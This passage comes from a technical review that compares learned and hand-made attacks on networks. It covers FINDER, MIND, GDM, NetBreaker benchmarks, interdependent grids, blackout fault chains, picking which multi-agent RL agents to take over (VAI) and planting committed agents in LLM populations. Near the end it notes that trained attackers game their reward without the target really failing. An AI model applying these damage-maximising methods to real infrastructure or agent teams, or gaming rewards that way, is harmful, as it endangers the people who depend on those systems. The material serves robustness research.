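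The Californian result means that the agent trained without rewired networks had an area more than five times MIND's. In the same paper, repeatedly removing the best-connected node, recounting connections each time, gave an area less than twice MIND's on those roads. So with the same design and amount of training, the agent could do far worse or clearly better than this simple rule, depending only on the variety of its training networks. The best attack, Explosive Immunization, had less than a quarter of MIND's area.

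The agent could handle the road network, which has a modularity of 0.975, even though no training network exceeded 0.85. But Hu and colleagues warn that learned policies do very well on networks like those in their training and can lose their advantage, or fall behind, on others. A tester who knows what kind of network to expect can therefore train the agent on similar ones. FINDER, for example, got better results when it was trained on generated networks with the same degrees as the target.

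Varied training may not fix every weakness. In six rounds, information travels only six links, and some power grids in Tian and colleagues' tests are more than 100 links across. The researchers suggest that this limited reach is why MIND did less well on technological networks. MIND has a node that gathers information from the whole network, but it gives every node the same summary, which doesn't distinguish one distant region from another.

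### Learning from solved examples

*Machine learning dismantling and early-warning signals of disintegration in complex systems* (Grassia, De Domenico and Mangioni, 2021) introduced GDM, an attacker that learns by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Its training networks have only 25 nodes, so a computer can find all the smallest sets of nodes whose removal shrinks the largest component to about 18% of the network. Each node's label is the share of these sets that contain it, and a graph neural network learns to predict the labels.

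On the line of seven nodes, with a target of two, the three optimal sets are nodes 3 and 5, nodes 3 and 6, and nodes 2 and 5. Nodes 3 and 5 would each get a label of 2/3, nodes 2 and 6 a label of 1/3, and the other three nodes a label of 0. An attacker that reproduced these labels would rank the middle node last, although it is the best first move for an agent trained on the whole curve.

GDM begins with four hand-made features of each node, including its degree and how closely its neighbours are linked to one another. FINDER and MIND rescore the nodes during the attack, but GDM's attack is static, so any plan has to fit into a single ranking.

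GDM can still plan to some extent. Grassia and colleagues tracked the nodes whose removal would split a component in two. On many networks, GDM first removed nodes whose loss did little damage, but removing them turned other nodes on its list into ones that would split a component. So an attacker can learn to prepare later damage by copying good answers, without receiving a reward.

A weakness of the labels is that they record how often each node appears in an optimal set but not which nodes belong together. Braunstein and colleagues found that combining the nodes most common across many near-optimal sets made a noticeably worse attack. Imitation also needs solved examples, which exhaustive search can supply only for very small networks. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to measure the damage, which is why MIND could train on networks up to eight times as large.

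Tian and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning also generalises better. On a random network of 1,000 nodes, GDM's removal order closely followed a ranking built from its own input features, and it did considerably worse than recomputed degree. MIND's order had little or no relation to that ranking. But GDM also uses different inputs and training networks from MIND and ranks the nodes only once, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning made the difference. On the real networks in the same paper, GDM came closer to MIND's results than FINDER did, although FINDER uses reinforcement learning and GDM does not. A fair test would train one design with and without reinforcement learning on the same networks. *NetBreaker* does not provide that test, because Yang and colleagues ran each method as its designers had released it.

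## Does the learned attacker beat hand-made methods on a network that stands still?

On passive networks, FINDER and MIND usually need slightly fewer removals than recomputed degree, which repeatedly removes the node with the most links and recounts links after each removal. The best theory-based methods need far fewer removals than either agent. The agents' designers reported better results, partly because they scored attacks differently and, in MIND's case, left some of the strongest competing methods out of the comparison.

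### What the designers reported

FINDER's designers tested it on nine real networks, ranging from hundreds to millions of nodes. They scored each attack as 100 times the area under the curve, which they followed until no nodes remained. FINDER averaged 8.92, compared with 9.22 for recomputed degree, 9.28 for Collective Influence, 9.42 for CoreHD, 9.81 for Min-Sum, 9.94 for Generalized Network Dismantling (GND) and 10.62 for belief-propagation decimation (BPD).

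FINDER beat recomputed degree by a small margin on all nine networks, with an area between 1% and 9% smaller. Collective Influence and GND both did slightly better than FINDER on a YouTube network.

CoreHD and BPD did worse than simply counting links, although they need fewer removals on random networks, probably because of how the attacks were scored. They use most of their removals to cut loops, which can leave the network largely connected until late in the attack. All that remaining connectivity adds to the area and worsens their score. FINDER was trained on this score, while the other methods were mostly built to minimise removals.

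FINDER's lead was much larger when some nodes cost more to remove than others. In two such tests it averaged 17.2 and 19.0, compared with 26.2 and 23.9 for GND and more than 40 for every other method. Most of those other methods target hubs regardless of cost, and in one of the tests a node's cost was proportional to its number of links. GND takes cost into account. A learned attacker may therefore be most useful when the attack has unusual costs that few people have written good rules for. The larger comparisons below don't test this, because they give every node the same cost.

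Tian and colleagues tested MIND on 48 real networks with between 128 and 1.4 million nodes. For each network they set MIND's area at 100 and scaled the other methods' areas to match, so a higher number means a weaker attack. The averages were 104.13 for GDM, 107.96 for Explosive Immunization, 109.1 for GND, 115.0 for FINDER and 119.9 for recomputed degree. MIND had a smaller area than recomputed degree on all 48 networks, and FINDER had a smaller area than recomputed degree on 39.

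MIND's lead over Explosive Immunization is less secure, because it depends on how one averages the results. MIND did better on 37 of the 48 networks, usually by a moderate margin, but Explosive Immunization did better on the other 11, sometimes by a huge margin. On San Francisco's roads, for example, Explosive Immunization's area was 15.5% of MIND's.

Setting MIND at 100 understates such defeats. The other method's score can't fall below 0, so one network can improve its total by at most 100 points, but a bad result can add any number of points. If Explosive Immunization is set at 100 instead, the same 48 results give MIND an average of about 118. A geometric mean, which doesn't depend on which method is set at 100, puts the two almost exactly level. Grassia and colleagues used the same kind of scale in their paper on GDM, with GDM at 100.

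### One protocol for 30 methods

*NetBreaker* is the broadest comparison of learned and hand-made methods. Yang and colleagues ran each of the 30 methods as its designers had released it, converted the output into an ordered list of removals, and measured every list with the same program. Their collection has 184 real networks and one synthetic one, ranging in size from 14 nodes to 1.69 million. Changjun Fan, the first author of the FINDER paper, also co-wrote *NetBreaker*, so its unflattering results for FINDER don't come from a competing team.

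The table gives the main results. The removal fraction and the area are medians over the networks on which each method finished, and lower is better for both.

| Method | Removal fraction | Area under the curve | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness, recomputed | 0.103 | 0.054 | 67.0% |
| CoreHD | 0.107 | 0.082 | 100% |
| BPD | 0.107 | 0.077 | 98.4% |
| Min-Sum | 0.109 | 0.083 | 96.8% |
| Explosive Immunization | 0.119 | 0.065 | 99.5% |
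| Collective Influence | 0.137 | 0.079 | 95.1% |
| MIND | 0.147 | 0.086 | 85.4% |
| FINDER | 0.153 | 0.092 | 100% |
| Degree, recomputed | 0.161 | 0.089 | 100% |
| GDM | 0.161 | 0.095 | 91.9% |
| Degree, fixed | 0.200 | 0.108 | 100% |
| Random order | 0.773 | 0.397 | 100% |

At the median fractions, a network of 10,000 nodes would need 2,000 removals with fixed degree, 1,610 with recomputed degree, 1,530 with FINDER and 1,070 with CoreHD. Recounting the links after each removal reduces the total by 390, and replacing the count with FINDER's learned policy reduces it by another 80. CoreHD also just counts links, but it ignores dead ends and puts back nodes that didn't need to be removed, and it needs 460 fewer removals than FINDER.

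These four methods finished on all 185 networks, so their medians cover the same set. This is fairly solid evidence that FINDER needs slightly fewer removals than recomputed degree, and that the best theory-based methods need fewer than either.

FINDER did not keep its lead on the area under the curve, although it was trained on that score. Its median area was 0.092, slightly worse than the 0.089 for recomputed degree. Explosive Immunization had the lowest median area (0.065) of the methods that finished on nearly all the networks.

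The other medians need more caution because each method failed on different networks. MIND finished on 158 networks, while recomputed betweenness finished on only 124. If a method fails mainly on large networks, its median mostly reflects smaller ones, where removal fractions may differ.

Yang and colleagues therefore also ranked the methods on each network, with any that failed placed below all that finished, and averaged the ranks. By removal fraction, the top four were BPD (average rank 4.45), CoreHD (4.83), Min-Sum (4.97) and Explosive Immunization (7.41). A learned method, Stable-AGDM with reinsertion, came fifth (8.26); it scores the nodes once and doesn't use reinforcement learning. Neither FINDER nor MIND reached the top five.

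MIND did better when ranked by area, the score it was built to improve. It came fourth out of 30 methods, even with 27 failures counted against it. Explosive Immunization led with an average rank of 3.37, followed by Collective Influence (6.45), BPD (9.33), MIND (9.70) and recomputed betweenness (9.84). CoreHD has a lower median area than MIND but a worse average rank, which shows that comparing medians from different sets of networks can be misleading.

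### Large networks and running times

Network size affected the results more than the kind of system the network represents. Yang and colleagues picked one method from each family and rescaled its average rank so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. BPD led in seven of the eight application areas. In the eighth, transport, recomputed betweenness did slightly better.

| Number of nodes | Betweenness, recomputed | BPD | FINDER |
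|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 0.153 | 0.172 | 0.457 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.092 | 0.104 | 0.489 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.675 | 0.064 | 0.440 |
| 100,000 or more | 0.734 | 0.147 | 0.242 |

Recomputed betweenness was slightly ahead of BPD on networks of up to 10,000 nodes, then fell far behind on larger ones because it so often failed to finish. FINDER's rank improved on the largest networks, probably in part because other methods failed there and dropped to the bottom. FINDER can handle every network, which is still an advantage over most other learned methods, but CoreHD can too.

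The better hand-made methods were also quick. CoreHD and BPD had median running times under two seconds, and Explosive Immunization took about one second. FINDER was also fast, though its time doesn't include training.

The slowest method was LLM4CN, in which a language model writes and revises a scoring program for each network. Its median time was 4,676 seconds, or about 78 minutes, and it finished on 54.6% of the networks. On the networks it finished, its median removal fraction was 0.195, higher than the 0.161 for recomputed degree on the full collection. The times are only a rough guide, because some programs ran on ordinary processors and others on graphics chips.

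### Why the studies disagree

One reason is the choice of competing methods. Tian and colleagues based their choice on the review by Artime and colleagues, and did not include CoreHD, BPD or recomputed betweenness, the three methods with the lowest removal fractions in the table of *NetBreaker* results above. FINDER's main comparison on real networks included CoreHD and BPD, but not recomputed betweenness.

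Two years before the learned attacker FINDER appeared, Wandelt and colleagues reimplemented 13 hand-made methods and tested them on 600 synthetic networks and 20 real ones. Recomputed betweenness gave the smallest area in 70–80% of cases. On most networks, CoreHD and a faster version of betweenness that samples paths came within 0.01 to 0.02 of its area.

Wandelt and colleagues point out that the designers of Collective Influence had compared it essentially only with degree-based attacks. Min-Sum's designers then compared it with Collective Influence and several other methods, but not with betweenness, a much older method that was stronger than both. Each new method therefore looked like an advance. Wandelt and colleagues recommend testing new methods against recomputed betweenness on small networks and against the sampled version on large ones.

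The choice of networks matters too, especially when researchers report an average. One Facebook network accounts for a third of FINDER's total score in its designers' test, because its area is much larger than the others. In MIND's test, Explosive Immunization's good average comes largely from two road networks and two large power grids. Medians and ranks are less sensitive to such cases, but they hide how badly a method can fail on a particular kind of network. MIND's good average would be a poor guide for someone who wants to attack or protect a road network.

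#### How much of the lead comes from reinsertion?

*NetBreaker* tests CoreHD, BPD and Min-Sum with a final reinsertion step, but tests FINDER and MIND without one. Yang and colleagues tested GDM with and without reinsertion, which cut its median removal fraction from 0.161 to 0.122. For Stable-AGDM, reinsertion cut the fraction from 0.195 to 0.114, moving the method from behind recomputed degree to just behind the leaders.

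FINDER's designers reported that reinsertion improves FINDER as well, but *NetBreaker* doesn't include a version of FINDER with reinsertion. If FINDER gained as much as GDM did, about 24%, its median would fall to roughly 0.116, which would remove most of the gap to CoreHD's 0.107. So a good part of CoreHD's lead may come from reinsertion rather than from choosing better nodes.

But reinsertion can't account for all of the hand-made methods' lead. Yang and colleagues describe no reinsertion step for Explosive Immunization or Collective Influence, yet these two methods had median removal fractions of 0.119 and 0.137, both lower than FINDER's and MIND's.

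CoreHD and CoreGDM follow almost the same steps, but CoreGDM picks nodes by GDM's learned scores instead of by their number of links. CoreGDM had a higher median removal fraction (0.120 compared with 0.107) and finished on only 91.4% of the networks. With similar surrounding steps, then, the learned scores did no better than counting links. GDM learned from solved examples, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning might do better in the same role. Yang and colleagues also used a version of CoreGDM written by a third party.

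#### Where the curve stops

FINDER trained on whole attacks, which could continue until no two nodes were connected, and its designers added up the area to the end of the attack. *NetBreaker* adds up the area only until its 10% target is reached, so anything FINDER does well after that point does not count.

The uncounted part of the area is small, but so are the differences between the methods. If an attack removed another 10% of the nodes after reaching the target, and the largest component averaged 5% of the original size over that stretch, the area would grow by 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. FINDER and recomputed degree differ by only 0.003, so the choice of stopping point could reverse their order, although nobody has shown that it does. The stopping point is fairer to MIND, because its training attacks also ended at 10%.

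Hu and colleagues describe a related problem with some programs that stop when they reach a target. Researchers then fill in the rest of the removal list by degree to draw a complete curve, so the last part of the curve measures the degree rule, not the method under test. Hu and colleagues avoid this by recording when each method reaches the target before they complete its list. In their experiments, the removal fraction and the area under the curve usually agreed, but the two scores ranked some pairs of methods differently.

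An unsuitable score can make a poor attack look good. Yang and colleagues also calculated the average share of node pairs still connected during each attack, up to the 10% target. Removing nodes at random ranked fifth out of 30 by this measure. A random attack reaches the target so slowly that it can spend many steps on an already damaged network, which lowers its average. The researchers use the figure to study how networks fragment, not to rank attacks overall.

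### A larger test on smaller networks

Adler, Grassia and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometry-Driven Network Automata for Complex Network Dismantling*, assembled an even larger collection, of 1,475 real networks, mostly to test a new family of hand-made rules called LGD-NA. These rules are based on the idea that nodes have hidden positions in some space, and that two linked nodes with few neighbours in common are probably far apart. A node with many such links holds distant regions of the network together, so the attacker should remove it early.

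The simplest of these rules gives node i the score

CND(i) = Σ 1 / (1 + cᵢⱼ)

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of node i, and cᵢⱼ is the number of neighbours that i and j share. The attacker removes the node with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats.

The eleven-node network from earlier shows how this rule differs from counting links. Any two members of the same group share three neighbours, so each link within a group counts for 1/4. The connector shares no neighbours with either gate, so each of its links counts for 1. An ordinary group member therefore scores 4 × 1/4 = 1, while a gate scores 1 + 1 = 2 and so does the connector. Degree ranks the connector last because it has only two links, but this rule ranks it joint first with the gates, which have five links each.

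Adler and colleagues ran their full comparison on the 1,296 networks with at most 5,000 nodes and 205,000 links. Because the full collection includes 529 brain networks, they first averaged the ranks within each of eight fields to keep any one field from dominating. Recomputed betweenness came first in every field. One of the new rules came second in most fields, including brain, internet and covert networks. In the others, GDM came second for infrastructure, GND for social networks, and a measure called fitness centrality for food webs.

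They also treated reinsertion more evenly than most earlier studies. In the main comparison they switched it off in the methods that normally include it. They then gave some of the best methods their most effective form of reinsertion and repeated the test on 1,237 networks. To keep this step from taking over the attack, they didn't let it put every node back and compute a new order, and they made it settle ties by reversing the original order. Recomputed betweenness and the new rules still did best. On these smaller networks, reinsertion doesn't explain why hand-made methods outperform GDM.

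The new rules did much worse in *NetBreaker*. The simple rule above had a median removal fraction of 0.168 and a median area of 0.093, both slightly worse than recomputed degree. It finished on 78.9% of the networks. The two studies used different networks, sizes and ways of averaging, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. But the drop shows that hand-made methods, too, can do better in their designers' own tests than in later tests by others.

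Claims about speed need similar care. On the largest network Adler and colleagues timed, one of their rules ran more than 63 times faster than betweenness, but they ran the rule on a graphics chip and betweenness on an ordinary processor. When both ran on ordinary processors, betweenness was faster.

Hu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about betweenness, which did worse than other methods in their tests on both damage and running time. Collective Influence and methods that split the network, such as GND, did best. But the study computed betweenness only once, at the start, and Wandelt and colleagues had also found that version weak. The study's networks were also small, with 100 to 800 nodes in the random ones and 19 to 193 in the eleven communication networks.

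If the target is a passive network whose nodes are all equally hard to remove, a tester can reasonably choose a method by the network's size. Up to about 10,000 nodes, recomputed betweenness is usually fast enough to use and hard to beat. On larger networks, CoreHD and BPD are better starting points for keeping the number of removals low, and Explosive Immunization is better for doing damage early. None of these methods needs training.

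## When do connection counts stop predicting damage?

The case for CoreHD, BPD and betweenness assumes that every node is equally hard to remove and that damage means breaking the network into disconnected pieces. Outside benchmark networks, both assumptions often fail. A well-guarded server is harder to attack than a neglected one, and a power cut can spread far beyond the first broken line. Learned attackers have a larger lead over link counting in such cases, but a hand-made rule written for the particular kind of damage can close much of the gap.

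### When hubs cost more

Suppose that removing a node takes one unit of effort for each link it has. In the eleven-node network, where a connector joins two groups of five, the total for all the nodes is 44 units. Removing a gate takes 5 units, or 11% of the total, and the largest group still connected has six nodes. Removing the connector takes 2 units, or 5%, and leaves groups of only five. An attacker that picks the node with the most links therefore spends two and a half times as much effort and does less damage.

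To include prices in the area under the curve, researchers multiply the largest component's share after each removal by that removal's share of the total price, then add up the results. An expensive removal that leaves the network mostly intact therefore adds a lot to the score.

When FINDER's designers weighted each node's removal by its number of links, FINDER's average area was 34% smaller than that of Generalized Network Dismantling (GND) and 63% smaller than that of recomputed degree. When all nodes had the same weight, FINDER had beaten recomputed degree by only 3%.

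On Gnutella, a file-sharing network, FINDER halved the largest component by removing nodes with 14.1% of the total node weight, while recomputed degree needed 40.3%. When both FINDER and GND could remove up to 20% of the weight, FINDER reduced the largest component to 35.3% of its original size and GND reduced it to 80.8%. On a network of millions of Flickr users, FINDER took about two hours, compared with two days for GND.

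GND is a fairer comparison for FINDER than recomputed degree, which ignores the weight assigned to removing each node. When the designers set these weights at random instead, FINDER's lead over GND fell to 21%.

When prices are random, another obvious rule is to divide each node's number of links by its price. The designers' main comparison doesn't include this rule. It would not help when prices are proportional to links, because every node would start with the same score. FINDER's lead is largest in that case, which is also where it is hardest to think of a simple alternative.

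### When one failure causes another

Some networks depend on each other. A power station may need a communications network to control it, and the communications network needs electricity. Researchers model this as two layers of links over the same nodes. A group of nodes keeps working only if, in both layers, its members can reach one another without leaving the group. The size of the largest such group replaces the size of the largest component.

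For example, suppose six nodes form a line in each of two layers, in the order 1–2–3–4–5–6 in the first and 1–4–2–5–3–6 in the second. After removing node 4, the largest connected group would have three nodes if only the first layer mattered and four if only the second did.

If both layers are required, no two nodes can still work together. The first layer splits into 1–2–3 and 5–6. Nodes 2 and 3 then lose their connection in the second layer, because their only path there runs through node 5, which is on the other side of the split. Nodes 5 and 6 lose theirs because their path runs through node 3, and node 1 has lost its only link in the second layer.

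Baxter, Timár and Mendes (2018), in *Targeted Damage to Interdependent Networks*, tested whether the best single-layer methods still work on interdependent networks. They used two random layers of 100,000 nodes, with an average of five links per node in each. Versions of CoreHD and Collective Influence adapted to two layers both did worse than removing the node with the most links across both layers.

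This is probably because CoreHD ignores dead ends, which matter little in a single network. In a layered network, a node at a dead end in one layer depends on a single link there, and if it fails in that layer, it also fails in the other. Failures spread through chains of such nodes, and the whole network can collapse while it still has many loops.

Baxter and colleagues therefore wrote a new rule, Effective Multiplex Degree (EMD), which gives each node i a weight:

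wᵢ = Σ wⱼ / (M × qⱼ)

The sum runs over the neighbours j of node i in every layer, M is the number of layers, and qⱼ is the number of links that j has in the layer where it is linked to i. A neighbour with few links in that layer counts for more, because losing one is more likely to make it fail. Each weight depends on the others, so the algorithm starts from the numbers of links and repeats the calculation until the weights settle, which takes only a few rounds.

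Suppose that in one layer of a two-layer network, one node has three neighbours with six links each, and another has two neighbours with no other links. If all the neighbours have a weight of 1, the first node gets 3/12 = 0.25 from that layer and the second gets 2/2 = 1. Counting links would rank the first node higher.

EMD needed fewer removals than any other quick method in most tests. When one layer was much denser or sturdier than the other, a version of CoreHD that attacked only the weaker layer did better, because the outcome then depends almost entirely on that layer.

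#### A learned attacker for layered networks

*Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks* presents MultiDismantler, a reinforcement-learning agent that extends FINDER to two layers. It trains on small artificial networks whose layers resemble each other, as they often do in real systems. Each node's embedding includes information from the same node in the other layer, and the agent learns how much weight to give each layer when scoring a removal.

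According to the paper's main text, no other method is designed for layered networks, but its supplement includes results for EMD. The table averages results over nine real networks, including airline routes, food trade and gene interactions. The cost to collapse is the share of the total cost that an attack uses before the largest working group falls below the square root of its original size. Lower values mean a more effective attack throughout the table.

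| Method | Area, equal prices | Area, price by links | Cost to collapse, equal prices | Cost to collapse, price by links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, recomputed | 0.119 | 0.342 | 0.188 | 0.504 |
| FINDER, layer by layer | 0.113 | 0.335 | 0.181 | 0.642 |
| EMD | 0.111 | 0.324 | 0.186 | 0.489 |
| MultiDismantler | 0.108 | 0.297 | 0.175 | 0.497 |

MultiDismantler has the smallest area in both cases, but its lead over EMD is only about 3% with equal prices and 8% when prices follow links. When prices follow links, EMD has a slightly lower average cost to collapse. MultiDismantler had the lower cost on six of the nine networks, but it did badly enough on a network of yeast genes to raise its average above EMD's.

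The table also shows a limit to FINDER's success with unequal prices. Its area is only 2% smaller than that of recomputed degree, and its total price for reaching collapse is the highest in the table. FINDER had been retrained for these prices in the MultiDismantler study, but it still scored each layer separately. The study also defined prices differently, counting only the links a node still has when it is removed.

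The researchers could check every possible attack on five small artificial networks of 10 to 30 nodes. MultiDismantler found the best attack on all five, EMD on two, and the recomputed-degree method on none.

Two further tests indicate that reinforcement learning helped little or not at all without a good representation of how failures spread. When the researchers cut the exchange of information between layers, the agent's average area rose to 0.117, barely better than recomputed degree. It rose to 0.140, about 17% worse than recomputed degree, when they trained the agent on ordinary single-layer networks with the nodes paired at random.

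Training on similar prices also helped MultiDismantler. After training on random prices spread evenly between 0 and 1, its area was about 8% smaller than EMD's on prices of the same kind. On two other kinds of random price, absent from its training, its area was 1% and 4% smaller.

### Blackouts

In a power grid, damage depends on how electricity flows, so a natural rule is to rank nodes by the load they carry instead of by their number of links. *Power Grid Defense Against Malicious Cascading Failure* (2014) tests this rule as a defense, in a game where an attacker tries to cut off as many customers as possible and a defender can protect a few nodes. It compares the rule with a minimax defense, which minimizes the worst possible loss.

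Protecting the nodes with the highest load worked about as well as the minimax defense against an attacker that played a minimax strategy, but it did worse against an attacker that tailored its choices to this defense. This is probably because some nodes carry little load but still cause large blackouts when they fail, and ranking by load leaves them unprotected.

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker to disconnect power lines in simulated grids run by other AI systems. These operators had won grid-control competitions and could reroute power during the attack. The attacker could strike only at fixed intervals, and its reward was the operator's reward with the sign reversed.

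The trained attacker cut the operators' performance by more than 90%, and Pan and colleagues report that it did far better than the other attacks they tried. It also worked against operators it had not trained on. But the grids were already fragile. Disconnecting lines at random cut one operator's reward by 74% on a small grid and another's by 88% on a larger one, so the 90% figure is weaker evidence that learning helped than it first appears.

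A trained attacker can also beat its competitors and still miss most of the danger. *Real-Time Risky Fault-Chain Search using Time-Varying Graph RNNs* (Dwivedi and Tajer, 2025) searches for fault chains, sequences of failures that together cause a blackout. The search has to look ahead, because a failure that cuts off few customers can overload the lines that fail next. The paper's agent uses a neural network that keeps a memory of earlier failures in the chain.

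On a standard test grid with 39 connection points, the agent looked for the 1,200 chains that cut off the most power. Its chains added up to 110 gigawatts of lost load, compared with 61 for the better of two earlier learned searches. The researchers also worked out the 1,200 worst chains exactly, and those added up to about 876 gigawatts, roughly eight times the agent's total.

The agent's advantage was less clear when each method had only five minutes, roughly the time a grid operator would have. The agent's best version found 80 gigawatts, compared with 69 for the better of the earlier searches, but its results varied by 39% between runs. Neither comparison included a hand-written rule, such as cutting the most heavily loaded line, so we can't tell from them whether learning was necessary.

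### Choosing which agents to take over

Counting links can also mislead an attacker when the nodes are AI agents that work as a team. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask which members of a large team would do the most harm if an attacker controlled them. Removing a node only takes away what it contributed, but a captured agent can also mislead its teammates or get in their way.

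The attacker first picks a fixed number of agents, then trains them to make the team fail. The other agents keep their trained behaviour throughout, so they don't learn to counter the attack. Testing every choice is infeasible because there are more than 10^139 ways to pick 100 agents out of 1,000, and each would need its own round of training.

Li and colleagues avoid most of that training by learning to predict the harm. Their method, VAI, has four steps:

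1. Record the team working normally, and learn from the recordings how much future reward depends on each agent's actions.
2. Train a second value function that predicts each agent's reward if an attacker controlled some of the team.
3. Choose the agents whose capture would lower the average predicted reward most.
4. Train only the chosen agents to attack, and measure how badly the team does.

The prediction in step 2 starts from the normal reward and subtracts a penalty at each moment:

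penalty = (ε + ξ + εξ) × ‖Q‖

Here ε is the attacker's control over the agent, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and ξ is the average control over the whole team. ‖Q‖ measures the size of the rewards the agent's possible actions lead to. The three terms in brackets cover harm from the agent's own capture, harm from captured teammates, and the combination of the two.

If an attacker fully controls 8 agents in a team of 64, ξ is 8/64 = 0.125. The number in brackets is then 1.25 for a captured agent and 0.125 for a free one. So a free agent's predicted reward also falls, by an amount that depends on how much is at stake where it is.

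Step 3 is the same kind of problem as choosing nodes to remove, and it is also NP-hard. Li and colleagues tried two ways of solving it. VAI-Greedy repeatedly adds the agent that lowers the predicted reward most. VAI-RL uses reinforcement learning to plan the whole selection.

#### How much did the learned estimate help?

The researchers compared both versions with five other methods in three simulations. In Battle, a team fights another team of the same size. In Taxi, drivers move around a map to meet ride requests. Vicsek is a rule-based model of a flock. They ran each simulation with two team sizes and three numbers of attackers, for a total of 18 tasks.

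The table gives the scores on six of them, with the spread across five runs from different random starts. A lower score means a stronger attack. "Best other method" is the best of three methods that use reinforcement learning or evolutionary search without VAI's estimate of harm.

| Task | Random choice | Most links | Best other method | VAI-Greedy | VAI-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, 8 of 64 | 298 ± 77 | 305 ± 45 | 295 ± 13 | 288 ± 9 | 282 ± 17 |
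| Battle, 16 of 64 | 97 ± 35 | 94 ± 35 | 81 ± 11 | 72 ± 20 | 78 ± 2 |
| Battle, 18 of 144 | 731 ± 117 | 693 ± 99 | 650 ± 50 | 611 ± 31 | 505 ± 31 |
| Battle, 36 of 144 | 250 ± 120 | 141 ± 77 | 131 ± 35 | 86 ± 35 | 86 ± 39 |
| Taxi, 16 of 100 | 172 ± 75 | 141 ± 6 | 141 ± 32 | 154 ± 9 | 187 ± 41 |
| Taxi, 36 of 100 | 884 ± 69 | 868 ± 23 | 794 ± 13 | 770 ± 30 | 652 ± 23 |

VAI produced the strongest attack in 17 of the 18 tasks. The exception was Taxi with 16 attackers among 100 drivers, where choosing the agents with the most links worked better than both versions of VAI, and VAI-RL did worse than choosing at random.

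At least nine of the 17 wins are narrow, with a gap to the best competing method that is smaller than the two methods' spreads added together. The Taxi scores are also odd, because they rise with the number of attackers even though a lower score is supposed to mean more damage. They can still be used to compare methods on the same task, but the Battle results are easier to trust.

Most of VAI's advantage seems to come from the estimate of harm. VAI-Greedy alone beat all five competing methods in the same 17 tasks, and VAI-RL beat VAI-Greedy in only 10 of 18. Two of the competing methods also used reinforcement learning but lacked the estimate, and usually did worse than VAI-Greedy. The estimate was accurate. Its correlation with the results of real attacks was 0.97 in Battle and 0.91 in Taxi, where 1 is the maximum.

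A more direct test would give the competing methods the same estimate, or give VAI-Greedy a cruder estimate. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps most when there are many attackers, because it can plan for how they work together. Their results give this little support, because VAI-RL beat VAI-Greedy in four of the six tasks with the most attackers and also in four of the six with the fewest.

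#### Why links were a poor guide

In these teams, two agents counted as linked if they could observe each other. Choosing the agents with the most links beat random choice in 15 of the 18 tasks, but the margin was larger than the two methods' spreads combined in only one task.

In Battle, the agents with the most links stand in the middle of the crowd, where they can see many teammates. The agents at the front do most of the fighting, so the team loses more when an attacker captures them. A captured agent also draws others in its row in the wrong direction, which weakens the group's attack.

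In Taxi, by contrast, most ride requests come from near the centre of the map, where drivers earn the most and tend to have more neighbours than drivers at the edge. This may be why link counts predicted damage better there. Taxi includes the only task where choosing drivers by link count clearly beat random choice, and the only one where it beat VAI. A captured driver can still do harm by blocking others on their way to the centre, which link counts don't measure.

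### Hubs in populations of language models

In some groups of AI agents, connection counts predict damage very well. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated populations of 10,000 agents that had settled on one of two words, such as "tall" rather than "short". They then added committed agents, which always use the other word, to see how many it takes to overturn the convention.

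The agents play a naming game. Two linked agents each choose a word, and both gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. To avoid running a language model millions of times, Passaro and colleagues used tables showing how four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, choose a word after each possible history.

They placed the committed agents at the nodes with the most links, at the nodes with the fewest, or at random. The table shows the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. Each entry is the median over all models and word pairs, with the mean in brackets.

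| Where the committed agents are | Network with large hubs | Network with nearly equal numbers of links |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes with the most links | 2.6% (9.0%) | 6.4% (14.5%) |
| Random nodes | 16.0% (21.1%) | 12.8% (19.0%) |
| Nodes with the fewest links | 34.9% (36.6%) | 15.4% (21.3%) |

On the network with large hubs, an attacker would typically need about 260 agents at the hubs, 1,600 at randomly chosen nodes or 3,490 at the least connected nodes. The means are higher than the medians because a few conventions were very hard to overturn. Position matters less on the other network, where most nodes have four or five links.

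Links predict damage here because they determine how often an agent can influence others. The simulation picks links at random, and both agents on a chosen link play. An agent with k links therefore plays on average 2k/⟨k⟩ times per round, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links, 8.64 in this network. The hubs have about 55 links on average and play nearly 13 times per round, while the least connected agents play about once. In Battle, being visible to many teammates gives an agent no such advantage.

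The model and the word mattered as much as the position. With random placement on the same network, the median share ranged from 0.1% for the less favoured words in Llama to 37% for the favoured words in Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Passaro and colleagues note that experiments from 2025 had found a similarly wide range, 2% to 67%, in populations where any agent could meet any other.

Such fully mixed populations can make a system look safer than it is. For Microsoft's Phi-4, overturning a favoured word took 28.8% of agents when everyone could meet everyone, but only 12.8% when each agent had four fixed partners. The opposite was true for Llama, where it took 23.7% in the mixed population and 30.7% with fixed partners.

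The study did not test a learned attacker. The 2.6% is only the best result from three simple placements, and an attacker that also learned which hubs reach different parts of the network, or which agents are easiest to sway, might need a smaller share. The game is also much simpler than real work, where an agent can check a claim, ignore a bad message or pass a task to someone else.

The contrast with Battle suggests a simple first experiment for testing a new team of agents. A tester could make the same number of agents faulty at the hubs, at random and at the least connected positions, and compare the damage. If faults at the hubs do far more harm, ranking agents by their number of links is a sensible place to start. If the three results are close, link counts probably don't predict damage well for that team, and it may be worth training a model to estimate the harm.

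## What carries over from removing nodes to attacking an AI model?

A single language model has no hubs to rank, so an attacker can't work out in advance which input will do the most damage. It has to write one, send it and see what happens. Some lessons from node removal still apply: it helps to learn from each attempt, to practise on many targets, and to compare a trained attacker with strong untrained ones. But damage is much harder to score, which is a serious problem for trained attackers because they learn to do whatever earns reward, even when the target hasn't really failed.

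| | Removing nodes from a passive network | Attacking an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | Every node and link | Part of the target's task, and its replies to a limited number of queries |
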